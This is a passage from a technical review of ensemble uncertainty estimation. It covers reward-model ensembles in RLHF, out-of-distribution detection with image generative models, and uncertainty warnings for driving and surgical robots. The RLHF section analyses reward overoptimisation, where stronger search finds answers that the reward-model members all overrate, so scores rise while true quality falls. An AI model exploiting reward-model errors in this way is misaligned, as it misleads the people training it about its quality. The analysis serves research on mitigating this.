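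LUCID's accuracy also depends on the size of the set. In a car test with random sideways pushes, it classified 2% of safe states as unsafe and 7% of unsafe states as safe. When the allowed KL divergence was doubled, it classified 73% of safe states as unsafe, and when it was halved, it classified 27% of unsafe states as safe. The number and variety of members have a similar effect on an ensemble minimum, but nothing calibrates them. On a real robot arm serving a fried egg, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

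### Reward models under heavy optimisation

The ensemble minimum can also be taken over the reward models used to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Unlike a density estimator's outputs, a reward model's scores don't have to add up to one, and if it learns only from comparisons, adding 10 to every score doesn't change the preferences it predicts. Engineers must therefore put the members on a common scale before taking a minimum, or the member whose scores are generally lowest will determine it.

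Too much training against one reward model leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) compares this to offline reinforcement learning, because the reward model is also trained on a limited, fixed dataset. It cites Coste et al. (2023) and Eisenstein et al. (2023) as evidence that ensembles of reward models reduce the problem, along with an earlier warning by Gleave and Irving that the members may be too similar. It proposes subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward, as MOPO does.

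A calculation shows what the minimum can and can't do here. Suppose a system writes 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality, the error that all members share and each member's own error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The averages for the chosen answer are approximately:

| Score used | True quality | Shared error | Total overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
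| One member | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Minimum of five members | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Taking the minimum improves the chosen answer and more than halves the overestimate. But the shared error in that answer goes up, because the search now selects less for individual members' errors and more for whatever the members agree on, whether or not it is correct. With 10,000 answers, the shared error under the minimum rises to about 2.5, and in this example the true quality rises too. If the members share their largest errors on strange answers that no human rated, a stronger search will find those answers, and the true quality can fall while every member's score goes up.

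## Whether ensembles of image models recognise unfamiliar inputs

A density estimator p(x) trained on photographs can give higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, so flagging inputs with low likelihood can fail badly. Choi and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Its AUROC for detecting the house numbers was 7.5%, which means that if one image is drawn from each dataset, the house number has the higher likelihood more than nine times out of ten.

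Other models share this problem with Glow. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports that different families of models trained on CIFAR-10 all assign higher likelihoods to SVHN. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) used PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The model averaged 3.20 bits per colour value on CIFAR-10 but only 2.15 on SVHN, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average log-likelihood was about 2,200 nats higher for SVHN images than for CIFAR-10 images.

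The method does work in the opposite direction. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a flow on SVHN, and its likelihood detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 98%.

### Density and typicality

The input with the highest density can be one that almost never occurs. An example is a Gaussian in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Its density is highest at the origin, but samples lie at a distance of about √784 = 28, because the squared distance is the sum of 784 squared coordinates that average 1 each. More than 99% of samples lie between 26 and 30 from the origin. The log-density is 392 higher at the origin than at radius 28, but the region around the origin has so little volume that samples almost never fall there.

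Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspect that something similar happens with images. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, had given its highest density to an all-black image, yet it never generated one. They propose to check whether an input is typical, which means that

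| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the model's entropy and ε is a tolerance. Under this rule, a likelihood that is too high is as suspicious as one that is too low. In the example, the left side is 392 at the origin and zero at radius 28.

An ensemble doesn't obviously help with this. Suppose the members are Gaussians whose centres differ by a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The variance of their log-densities then rises from about 0.04 at the origin to 7.9 at radius 28. The WAIC score is the mean log-likelihood minus this variance, so it falls faster with distance from the origin than a single log-likelihood does. When Choi and colleagues fitted ten Gaussians to simulated data, the score also fell steadily with distance from the origin, and they concluded that it should not be able to recognise SVHN as unfamiliar.

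### A test that should have failed

The ensemble consisted of five Glow models with different starting values, each trained on the full dataset without bootstrapping. Variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a short code, reconstruct it, and provide an approximate likelihood, replaced Glow for the clothing pictures and for credit-card transactions. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

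| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | One model, likelihood | Five models, WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 7.5 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA, photographs of celebrities | 75.6 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, reduced in size | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, flipped left to right | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, flipped top to bottom | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, handwritten digits | 42.3 | 76.6 |
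| Normal card transactions | Fraudulent transactions | 94.6 | 94.7 |

The ensemble helped greatly on SVHN and CelebA, but not everywhere. It failed to detect photographs flipped left to right, which does no harm because they still look ordinary. It also failed to detect upside-down photographs, which matters more because an upside-down truck, for example, is unusual. In card fraud detection, adding four models improved the score by only a tenth of a percentage point.

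Choi and colleagues also tested images that they had altered to get a high likelihood. A single autoencoder trained on digits scored all of them as more familiar than real digits, for an AUROC of 0%, while the ensemble reached 100%. The ensemble probably helps because an alteration that exploits the quirks of one network may not work on another.

Choi and colleagues also attribute the SVHN result to variation among the ensemble's members. Glow maps each image to a point in a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, so familiar images should land near radius 55.4, but the average radius for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54. It varied more from model to model for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. The researchers hypothesise that the likelihood of such different images depends heavily on a model's starting values and settings. If so, the ensemble works on SVHN because its members make different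 errors there, and it still doesn't measure typicality.

By a rough calculation from the PixelCNN++ figures, if the members agreed closely on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 47 on SVHN would cancel SVHN's advantage of 2,200. This is because the score subtracts the variance, and 47 squared is about 2,200. A standard deviation of 47 is only about 1% of the log-likelihood of an average SVHN image, so a small change in training could determine whether the method works.

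The score also depends on the unit. In bits per colour value, the same advantage is 1.05 and the same variance is 0.0005, which is far too small to matter. Comparing published WAIC scores therefore requires checking the unit, and also the formula. *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (2022) prints the formula with likelihoods in place of log-likelihoods, which, taken literally, gives a different score.

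The original tables also probably contain a miscopied column. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues report how well the variance among several generative adversarial networks, another type of image model, detects unfamiliar inputs. All eight values for Fashion-MNIST are identical to those for an unrelated statistic of the autoencoders in the main table. The WAIC column doesn't have this problem.

### Attempts to repeat the result

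Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models and could not reproduce the SVHN result. The WAIC scores of the house numbers overlapped with those of the photographs or were higher. They had used a different optimiser from Choi and colleagues and had not stopped training early, but changing either made no difference. They also object that nobody has rigorously argued why WAIC should measure how well an input fits a model.

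Two other groups tested WAIC with five members and published AUROC values, here in per cent:

| Training data and unfamiliar images | Experiment | One model, likelihood | Five models, WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Choi and colleagues | 7.5 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Ren and colleagues | 9.5 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Bomatter and colleagues | 10.5 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | Choi and colleagues | 75.6 | 99.7 |
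| CIFAR-10, CelebA | Bomatter and colleagues | 49.6 | 45.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | Choi and colleagues | 42.3 | 76.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | Ren and colleagues | 8.9 | 22.1 |

These are not exact replications, because Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++ and Bomatter and colleagues used continuous flows, which move random noise gradually towards an image. But a method that works only with one group's version of Glow is of little use for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues also tried WAIC on DNA sequences, to recognise types of bacteria discovered after the training data. It raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 62.8%.

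Experiments by Bomatter and colleagues suggest that WAIC failed because the variance among the members was mostly noise that had little to do with whether an image was familiar. With models trained on SVHN, where the likelihood already worked, WAIC reduced the AUROC from 98.0% to 74.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.9% to 73.6% for CelebA. In five of their six pairs of datasets, it moved the AUROC towards 50%, as such noise would. The distributions of the variance for familiar and unfamiliar images also overlapped heavily.

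*Resultant* (2024) argues that WAIC should improve on a single likelihood if the number of models is very large, but that the computation required limits people to about five, too few for the argument to hold. Alexander Alemi, one of the three researchers who proposed WAIC, later co-wrote a paper that criticises it, *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020). The paper notes that WAIC doesn't address the behaviour of likelihoods in high dimensions and may therefore be unreliable elsewhere.

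### What the minimum would do

All of these experiments scored images by WAIC and none tested the ensemble minimum, but there is a limit on how well it could do. If every member gives a house number a higher likelihood than a photograph, the house number's minimum likelihood across the ensemble is also higher than the photograph's. The minimum can therefore rank a pair correctly only if at least one member does. With five members that each rank 7.5% of pairs correctly, at least one is right in at most 37.5% of pairs, so the AUROC of the minimum can't exceed 37.5%, which is worse than guessing.

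The same limit applies to the maximum, the mixture, the mean log-likelihood and CVaR. It doesn't apply to the mean minus the variance, which can fall when a member's score rises. That property is a defect in a planner, but it also made an AUROC of 100% possible. The limit doesn't count against planning by the minimum, because it concerns comparisons between different images, and RIP uses the minimum to compare plans in the same scene.

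Another option is to ignore how high the likelihoods are and look only at how much they differ. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide each member's likelihood by the sum over all members to get a weight wₖ, and compute

D = 1 / Σₖ wₖ²

D equals the number of members if they all give the input the same likelihood, and is close to 1 if one member's likelihood is far above the rest. A low D counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Because D depends only on the ratios between the members' likelihoods, it doesn't change if all members overrate images of house numbers by the same factor. The members were autoencoders drawn by a sampling method meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato report that D clearly outperformed earlier detectors on common benchmarks.

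However, D is sensitive to very small differences in log-likelihood. Three members with log-likelihoods of −4,000, −4,005 and −4,010 give a D of 1.01, almost the lowest possible value, although their scores differ by a fraction of a per cent. If separately trained members also differ by this much on familiar images, D will be close to 1 for familiar and unfamiliar images alike.

### Competing explanations for the failure

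Whether an ensemble can help depends on why the likelihood fails. If the models estimate the density badly and make different errors, comparing them can reveal those errors. But if images of house numbers really do lie in a region of high density, accurate models will all assign them high likelihood, and comparing the models won't show that the images are unfamiliar.

Typicality is an explanation of the second kind, and the evidence for it is mixed. Nalisnick and colleagues applied their test to groups of images. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all groups of ten, with about 1% false alarms. But when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, it flagged only about 20% of groups, even with 150 images in each. For a Glow model trained on faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs and of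 faces had nearly the same distribution, so no test that uses only the likelihood can separate the two. Bomatter and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues, who reject typicality as the explanation and blame errors in the models' estimates.

Ren and colleagues blame the background. In their clothing pictures, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels, and digits have a lot of black around them. In DNA, it depended strongly on the share of the letters G and C, which says little about the type of bacterium. Their remedy uses two models. The first trains on the original data, and the second on copies in which random changes have destroyed the meaningful patterns but left the background statistics largely intact. The score is the difference

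log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the second model. Both models give the background about the same likelihood, so it cancels. The AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93% for SVHN, from 8.9% to 99.4% for digits, and from 62.6% to 75.5% for bacteria. To choose how many random changes to make, Ren and colleagues used a different set of unfamiliar data, which may not be available in practice. With artificial unfamiliar images instead, they still reached 95.8% for digits.

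Serrà and colleagues offer a related explanation, that simple images get high likelihoods. An image with large plain areas has few details to predict and compresses to a small file, so they correct the likelihood for the size of the compressed image. Bomatter and colleagues found that this correction raised the AUROC for SVHN to 78.2% with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 17.9% to 7.7% with a model trained on faces. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) reports that the likelihood of unfamiliar images is also sensitive to the simple starting distribution the designer chooses for the model.

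Most of these explanations are compatible. Plain images can have a high density because they are easy to predict, and still be atypical because they make up so few of the images a model could generate. The density estimates can also be wrong, which is the only one of these effects that an ensemble could expose.

### Detectors that need only one model

Later detectors mostly take more information from one model instead of training several. DoSE, by Morningstar and colleagues, computes several statistics for each image. With a flow, these are the log-likelihood and its two components: the density of the point the image maps to and the correction for stretching. DoSE then checks how common each value is among the training images, so either an unusually high or an unusually low value can mark an image as unfamiliar. *Forte* (2024), which applies typicality to learned representations of images,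 still described DoSE as the best earlier method that needs neither labels nor unfamiliar examples.

The newest of these detectors is Signal in the Noise (SITN), which Bomatter and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The flow runs backwards and turns the image into 3,072 noise values.
2. A standard statistical test measures how far the distribution of these values is from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
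3. A second statistic measures whether neighbouring or distant values are correlated, based on how unevenly the noise is spread over different frequencies.
4. SITN converts both results into percentiles, using familiar images held out from training, and takes the higher one as its score.

SITN can detect inputs that a test of typicality misses. In the 784-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose coordinates are all 1 lies at radius 28, so it counts as typical. But 784 identical values look nothing like draws from a normal distribution, so SITN would flag the point.

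Bomatter and colleagues compared the detectors on single images, using models trained on CIFAR-10. The values are AUROC in per cent.

| Detector | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 79.0 | 42.1 |
| Correction for compressed size | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| DoSE | 80.2 | 43.2 |
| SITN | 94.6 | 67.1 |

SITN also did well with a model trained on faces, reaching 91.0% for CIFAR-10 and 98.6% for SVHN. On CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial damage such as blur, fog or noise, it averaged 85%, compared with 78% for DoSE and 59% for the plain likelihood. An operator can set the threshold from familiar images alone, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

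SITN mistakenly flags some familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow doesn't turn those backgrounds into proper noise. Its AUROC of 67% for faces is too low for an alarm. Bomatter and colleagues compared it only with methods published by 2021, so the test doesn't show that it is the best detector available.

Detectors based on diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images in many small steps, have also had impressive scores. DiffPath, a 2024 method by Heng and colleagues, measures how fast and how sharply the path between image and noise changes. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 99.9% when the researchers enlarged the smaller images, which blurs them, but 50.2% when they shrank the larger images instead. The detector was apparently detecting the blur rather than the content.

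The case for using an ensemble of models of p(x) is therefore weak. WAIC needs five trained models, but SITN beat it using only one in all six comparisons by Bomatter and colleagues. They didn't test an ensemble of SITN detectors, which might do better than a single detector.

Ensembles of classifiers have a better record. Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks that assign images or DNA sequences to known classes, and used the result to detect inputs from outside those classes:

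| Test | One classifier | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 91.0 | 93.7 | 94.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 73.4 | 83.9 | 85.7 |
| Known and new bacteria | 63.4 | 68.2 | 69.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the first five members. A classifier estimates the probability of an outcome given an input, so it resembles RIP's driving models more than a model of p(x) does. But these detectors use the averaged prediction, which mixes noise in the data with epistemic uncertainty, so the gain doesn't show that disagreement among the members is by itself a good sign of an unfamiliar input.

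## Whether disagreement warns of unfamiliar scenes in driving and robotics

A detector in a car may be meant to warn that the scene is unlike the training data, that the model's prediction is wrong, or that a crash is about to happen. These don't always occur together, so a detector can succeed at one target and fail at another. A model trained in Moscow can correctly predict that a parked car in Tel Aviv will stay where it is, even though the scene is new. On a familiar street, the prediction can be wrong because a driver turns without signalling. A wrong prediction about a car two lanes away may do no harm.

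### RIP's crash test

Filos and colleagues tested RIP's warning against the third target. For each method, they collected 50 scenes from the CARNOVEL driving tasks that led to a crash and checked its uncertainty four seconds before the crash, an interval taken from studies of drivers' reaction times. They measured RIP's uncertainty as the variance of the members' log-likelihoods for a plan, and the single deep imitative model's uncertainty as the plan's negative log-likelihood. They found the variance useful for detecting crashes in advance, but not the single model's score.

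This is encouraging, because a cautious planner tends to choose plans on which the members agree, and that could have hidden the danger. But the 50 crashes can only be used to measure how many crashes a given threshold would miss. An alarm that is always on would miss none, so we also need to know how often the threshold would trigger on drives that end safely, which requires data from those drives.

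False alarms matter because crashes are rare. If one in every 1,000 four-second stretches of driving ended in a crash, an alarm that caught 90% of these and triggered falsely in 5% of the others would interrupt the driver about 45 times an hour, with about 55 false alarms for every correct one. Filos and colleagues report neither a false alarm rate nor an AUROC. They define a detection score, the correlation between infractions and uncertainty, but report no value for it.

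The comparison with the single model also changes both the number of models and the statistic. Computing the ensemble's mean log-likelihood on the same scenes would have shown whether the variance itself made the difference. The two scores were also tested on different scenes, because each method supplied its own 50 crashes.

### Handing over to the driver

AdaRIP, which hands control to an expert driver when the variance of the chosen plan's scores exceeds a threshold τ, depends on how well engineers can set τ. For example, with 50 crash scenes as validation data and an acceptable miss rate of 10%, τ would lie just above the fifth-lowest variance. A sample this small sets τ only roughly, because five misses in 50 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The procedure also needs examples of the failures it is meant to prevent, which are easy to collect in a simulator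 but not on a road. UNISafe, the latent safety filter, instead set its threshold from familiar runs, which limits false alarms but not misses.

To test AdaRIP, Filos and colleagues used the simulator's autopilot as the expert on the CARNOVEL tasks where RIP had done worst. The success rate rose as the system collected more demonstrations. In their examples, RIP detects an unfamiliar scene but still fails there, while AdaRIP gets help from the expert, learns from it, and then drives the scene safely with low variance.

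This shows that the members can learn from the extra data. It is weaker evidence that variance is a good signal for when to request demonstrations, because Filos and colleagues report no comparison with demonstrations collected at random moments. The autopilot was also an unusually convenient expert because it could take over instantly, whereas a human driver who has stopped paying attention needs time to understand the situation.

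Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. They leave both problems to future work. Forgetting might make a car that has just learned roundabouts worse at ordinary junctions, and if all the members forget in the same way, the variance would not reveal the decline. The threshold may also need resetting after updates, because members trained on the same new examples will probably agree more than before.

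### A larger test with real recordings

*Shifts* tested the first two targets on its 600,000 recorded scenes. The evaluation data contained about 27,000 familiar scenes from Moscow and 10,000 shifted scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. The shifted scenes in a separate development set came from three other places. Each ensemble gave an uncertainty score to every prediction of another vehicle's path. The table shows how well that score distinguished shifted scenes from Moscow scenes, measured by AUROC in per cent.

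| Type of member | Development, one model | Development, five models | Evaluation, one model | Evaluation, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 51.0 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 52.1 |
| Deep imitative model | 51.8 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 50.9 |

All the values are close to what guessing would give, and five models did slightly worse than one in every comparison. But the shift raised the displacement error of five recurrent networks by 26%.

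The scores were much better at finding wrong predictions. *Shifts* measures this with an error-retention curve, which plots the error that would remain if a human corrected the most uncertain predictions first against the share of predictions left uncorrected. The area under the curve is the error-retention score, and lower is better. If the uncertainty were unrelated to the errors, the area would be about half the average error, because correcting any share of the predictions would remove the same share of the error.

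The error measure is a corrected negative log-likelihood, which is zero for a perfect prediction and about 25 if every position is a metre off in both directions. A single recurrent network had an average error of 67.9 on the evaluation data, so a useless uncertainty score would give an area of about 34. The area was 12.91 with one network and 10.57 with five.

Most of this 18% improvement probably came from ranking the errors better rather than making them smaller, because the average error fell by only 4%, to 65.2. But the deep imitative models had a worse area with five members than with one (15.16 against 14.32).

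### What the score measured

The appendix of *Shifts* explains how the ensembles arrived at their uncertainty scores, and the procedure differs from RIP's variance in an important way:

1. Each member generates ten possible paths.
2. Every member scores every path by its log-likelihood.
3. The system averages the members' scores for each path and keeps the five paths with the highest averages.
4. It averages those five values and reverses the sign.

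The result is high when even the best paths have low likelihoods, but it does not measure disagreement. If two members both give every path a score of −10, the uncertainty is 10, and if one gives −2 and the other −18, it is still 10. RIP's variance would be 0 in the first case and 64 in the second. The near-chance AUROC is therefore little evidence about how well the variance that Filos and colleagues recommend would work. It is closer to a test of the negative log-likelihood, which had already failed as a crash warning for a single model.

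The appendix also tests a second aggregate, the mean minus the standard deviation, which does partly reflect the members' disagreement when it combines their scores. The system then applies the same rule to the scores of the five best paths, where the standard deviation measures how much the paths' scores differ rather than how much the members disagree. The table compares the two aggregates for recurrent networks on the evaluation data, along with versions that use Monte Carlo dropout.

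| Ensemble and aggregate | Shifted scenes, AUROC | Error-retention score |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 52.8 | 12.91 |
| Five networks, mean | 52.1 | 10.57 |
| Five networks, mean minus standard deviation | 51.4 | 10.88 |
| One network with dropout | 53.7 | 10.22 |
| Three networks with dropout, mean minus standard deviation | 53.9 | 9.39 |
| Five networks with dropout, mean minus standard deviation | 54.5 | 9.57 |

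Subtracting the standard deviation did not help the ordinary ensemble with either target. The average likelihood remains part of the score and could easily mask a useful signal from the disagreement. One network with dropout also had a slightly better error-retention score than five networks without it, which counts against the view that separately trained members are worth the extra computation. However, the dropout network's average error was also lower, so its advantage may not come from better uncertainty estimates.

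### Disagreement about the weather

A weather task in *Shifts* compares disagreement with total uncertainty. Ensembles of ten decision-tree models predicted the temperature or the type of precipitation from 123 weather measurements and forecasts. The training data came from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, while the shifted evaluation data came from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July.

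The table gives, in per cent, the AUROC for detecting the shift and the F1 area, which is higher when the uncertainty better separates acceptable predictions from bad ones.

| Task | Uncertainty score | Shift, AUROC | Acceptable predictions, F1 area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Total variance | 66.0 | 52.4 |
| Temperature | Variance of the members' means | 78.3 | 49.8 |
| Precipitation | Entropy of the averaged prediction | 66.8 | 57.9 |
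| Precipitation | Mutual information | 83.4 | 57.0 |

Across all the scores and both the development and evaluation data, measures of disagreement reached 78% to 85% for detecting the shift, while measures of total uncertainty reached 63% to 67%. Total uncertainty was slightly better for finding acceptable predictions, which fits the fact that predictions can be wrong through chance as well as lack of knowledge, and total uncertainty includes both. Disagreement is therefore the better measure for detecting when a car has entered unfamiliar territory, but total uncertainty may be better for detecting when its predictions are likely to be wrong.

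### Why the driving score missed the shift

*Shifts* suggests that the driving scores failed because the data uncertainty was large in every city. This is plausible, because nobody can be sure where a car approaching a junction will be in five seconds, whatever the city. The dataset's creators also favoured scenes on which Yandex's own prediction system had made mistakes, so even the Moscow scenes were harder than usual.

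The choice of score probably matters too, since replacing total uncertainty with disagreement added 12 to 17 points in the weather task. But it can't be the whole explanation, because total uncertainty still detected the change of climate with an AUROC of about 66%. A likelihood-based score can evidently detect some shifts. In the same study's translation task, news articles were familiar and Reddit posts were not, and the average negative log-likelihood of the translations separated the two with an AUROC of 79% for one model and 80% for three.

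A third possibility is that many of the shifted driving scenes were not very unusual. The labels describe the city and the weather, not how hard it is to predict a particular car's motion. Across the evaluation recordings, *Shifts* counts about 434,000 vehicles as standing still and only about 56,000 as turning left or right. A stationary car in Ann Arbor poses much the same problem as one in Moscow, so it is reasonable for a detector to treat them alike, even though this lowers the AUROC.

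Computing RIP's variance on the same scenes would help separate these explanations. If the variance were also near 50%, the choice of score would not be the cause. Researchers could then check whether the variance at least rises for vehicles that turn or drive through snow, where the shift affects the task more.

### Training the score to match the errors

Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, used the same dataset and the same kind of likelihood score, but aimed directly at the second target. They count a prediction as accurate if its average displacement error is below 1.6 metres and as certain if its log-likelihood exceeds a threshold. Their measure of success is

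(accurate and certain + inaccurate and uncertain) / all predictions

For example, if 60 of 100 predictions are accurate and certain and 20 are inaccurate and uncertain, the measure is (60 + 20)/100 = 0.8. They add its negative logarithm to the usual training objective, replacing the counts with smooth approximations so that gradient training can improve the measure.

Even without the extra term, a single recurrent network's score detected inaccurate predictions with an AUROC of 76% in Moscow and 82% in the shifted scenes. This kind of score could therefore rank predictions fairly well within each group, even though it could not be used to distinguish Moscow from Tel Aviv. One likely reason is that some movements are harder to predict than others wherever they occur. The extra term raised the AUROC over all scenes from 76% to 81%, and the correlation between uncertainty and error from 0.48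 to 0.57.

Kose and colleagues also trained ensembles of three. Here the error-retention score uses distances in metres, and lower is again better:

| Recurrent networks | Displacement error | Error-retention score |
|---|---|---|
| One, usual training | 1.48 | 0.416 |
| Three, usual training | 1.42 | 0.384 |
| One, with the extra term | 1.46 | 0.330 |
| Three, with the extra term | 1.30 | 0.308 |

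Changing the objective improved the error-retention score more than adding two networks did, and the two changes worked well together. However, the baseline was weak: in *Shifts*, a single recurrent network without the extra term scored 0.268 on the development data and 0.293 on the evaluation data, both better than the best result in this table. So the extra term might help a stronger network less.

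The objective also has a loophole, since it gives as much credit for inaccurate predictions marked as uncertain as for accurate ones marked as certain. With the plain version of the term, the recurrent network's displacement error rose from 1.48 to 1.88 metres. Kose and colleagues fixed this by giving accurate, certain predictions three times the weight. They did not report how well the trained score detects a change of city.

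### Competition entries with and without ensembles

A competition on the *Shifts* driving data ranked entries by the error-retention score. Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2021) came third with a RIP ensemble that combined its members by the minimum, which they describe in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*. Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021) came second without an ensemble. In *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, they represented the road and the vehicles as a graph of connected lines, and trained one network to predict paths and another to estimate uncertainty.

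The uncertainty network is distance-aware. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a method that gives a variance along with each prediction, and a limit on the network's weights is meant to keep its representations of different scenes distinct. The network produces the variance in one pass, without comparing ensemble members.

| Method | Average error | Error-retention score | Score divided by error |
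|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, five networks with the mean | 65.1 | 10.57 | 0.16 |
| Third place, RIP with the minimum | 61.9 | 8.64 | 0.14 |
| Second place, distance-aware network | 15.6 | 2.62 | 0.17 |

The second-place score was much better than the ensembles' scores, but the average error was also about four times smaller. Dividing the score by the average error roughly measures how well each method ranked its own mistakes, with 0.5 being no better than chance. By this measure, the distance-aware network was no better than the ensembles. The ratio also depends on whether a few large errors dominate, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

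Another result from Pustynnikov and Eremeev supports this. When they improved the path-prediction network and kept the same type of uncertainty network, the score fell from 2.94 to 2.62. They conclude that their model can detect out-of-distribution examples, but they report no AUROC for this, only evidence that high uncertainty tends to accompany large errors.

The third-place entry doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum either, because Tseng and colleagues also replaced the part of the network that processes the map, added an attention layer, and trained on distance errors as well as likelihood. They also describe the worst-case rule ambiguously, as choosing the prediction with the lowest confidence, which, taken literally, is not RIP's rule.

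### Warnings for robots

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble to decide when a surgical robot should return control to the surgeon. The ensemble's members are diffusion policies, which turn noise into a sequence of movements. They were trained on about 100 simulated demonstrations of inserting a needle into artificial tissue. The robot follows the average of the members' movements, and the largest entry in the covariance of those movements measures their disagreement. A statistical test at the 5% significance level then compares this entry with values from familiar runs.

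They tried four kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped at step 8 | 12 | Warning at step 30 |
| Camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | Warnings throughout |
| Tissue moved before insertion | 9 | Uncertainty rose only sometimes |
| Tissue moved after insertion | 27 | Warning at about step 70 |

The warning about the needle came 22 steps late, probably because the tissue or the gripper hid most of the needle from the camera. The members would then have received almost the same picture as before, which would have kept their disagreement low. The failure to warn when the tissue moved before insertion mattered less, because most of the new positions resembled starting positions from the training data and the robot adjusted to them.

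Empleo and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate, and one is hard to infer because their detector used the highest uncertainty across all runs of an experiment at each step. If a single familiar run has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold at a given step, and the runs are independent, the highest of 12 has a 46% chance and the highest of 27 has a 75% chance. A real operation provides only one run, so warnings could come later than in the table or not at all. Even with a 5% false alarm rate, a system that repeated the test 80 times during a familiar operation would interrupt the surgeon four times on average.

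They also point out that the measure can be high in a familiar scene if several actions are equally good. Each diffusion policy contributes one random sample, so if an obstacle can be passed equally well on the left or the right, the samples from four well-trained members will all pass on the same side only one time in eight. The rest of the time, the covariance will be high. RIP's variance avoids this problem because all its members score the same plan. As a second safeguard, Empleo and colleagues designed a controller that keeps the needle inside a fixed region whatever the ensemble predicts, though they could test it only on a recorded run.

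*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method meant to warn that a robot's current attempt will fail. Unlike AdaRIP, it doesn't need examples of failure. It computes a score throughout each run and uses conformal prediction to set a band of acceptable values. The study evaluates detectors partly by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successful runs and on failed ones. This counts false alarms as well as misses, so an alarm that is always on would get 50%.

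Scores calculated from an already trained policy classified most runs as successes because the values for successful and failed runs overlapped. Such a detector may rarely give a false alarm, but it misses most failures. Scores from models trained specifically for detection had narrower bands and separated the two groups better. With the fastest score, the average warning came before a successful run would have finished, though that doesn't guarantee enough time to prevent the failure.
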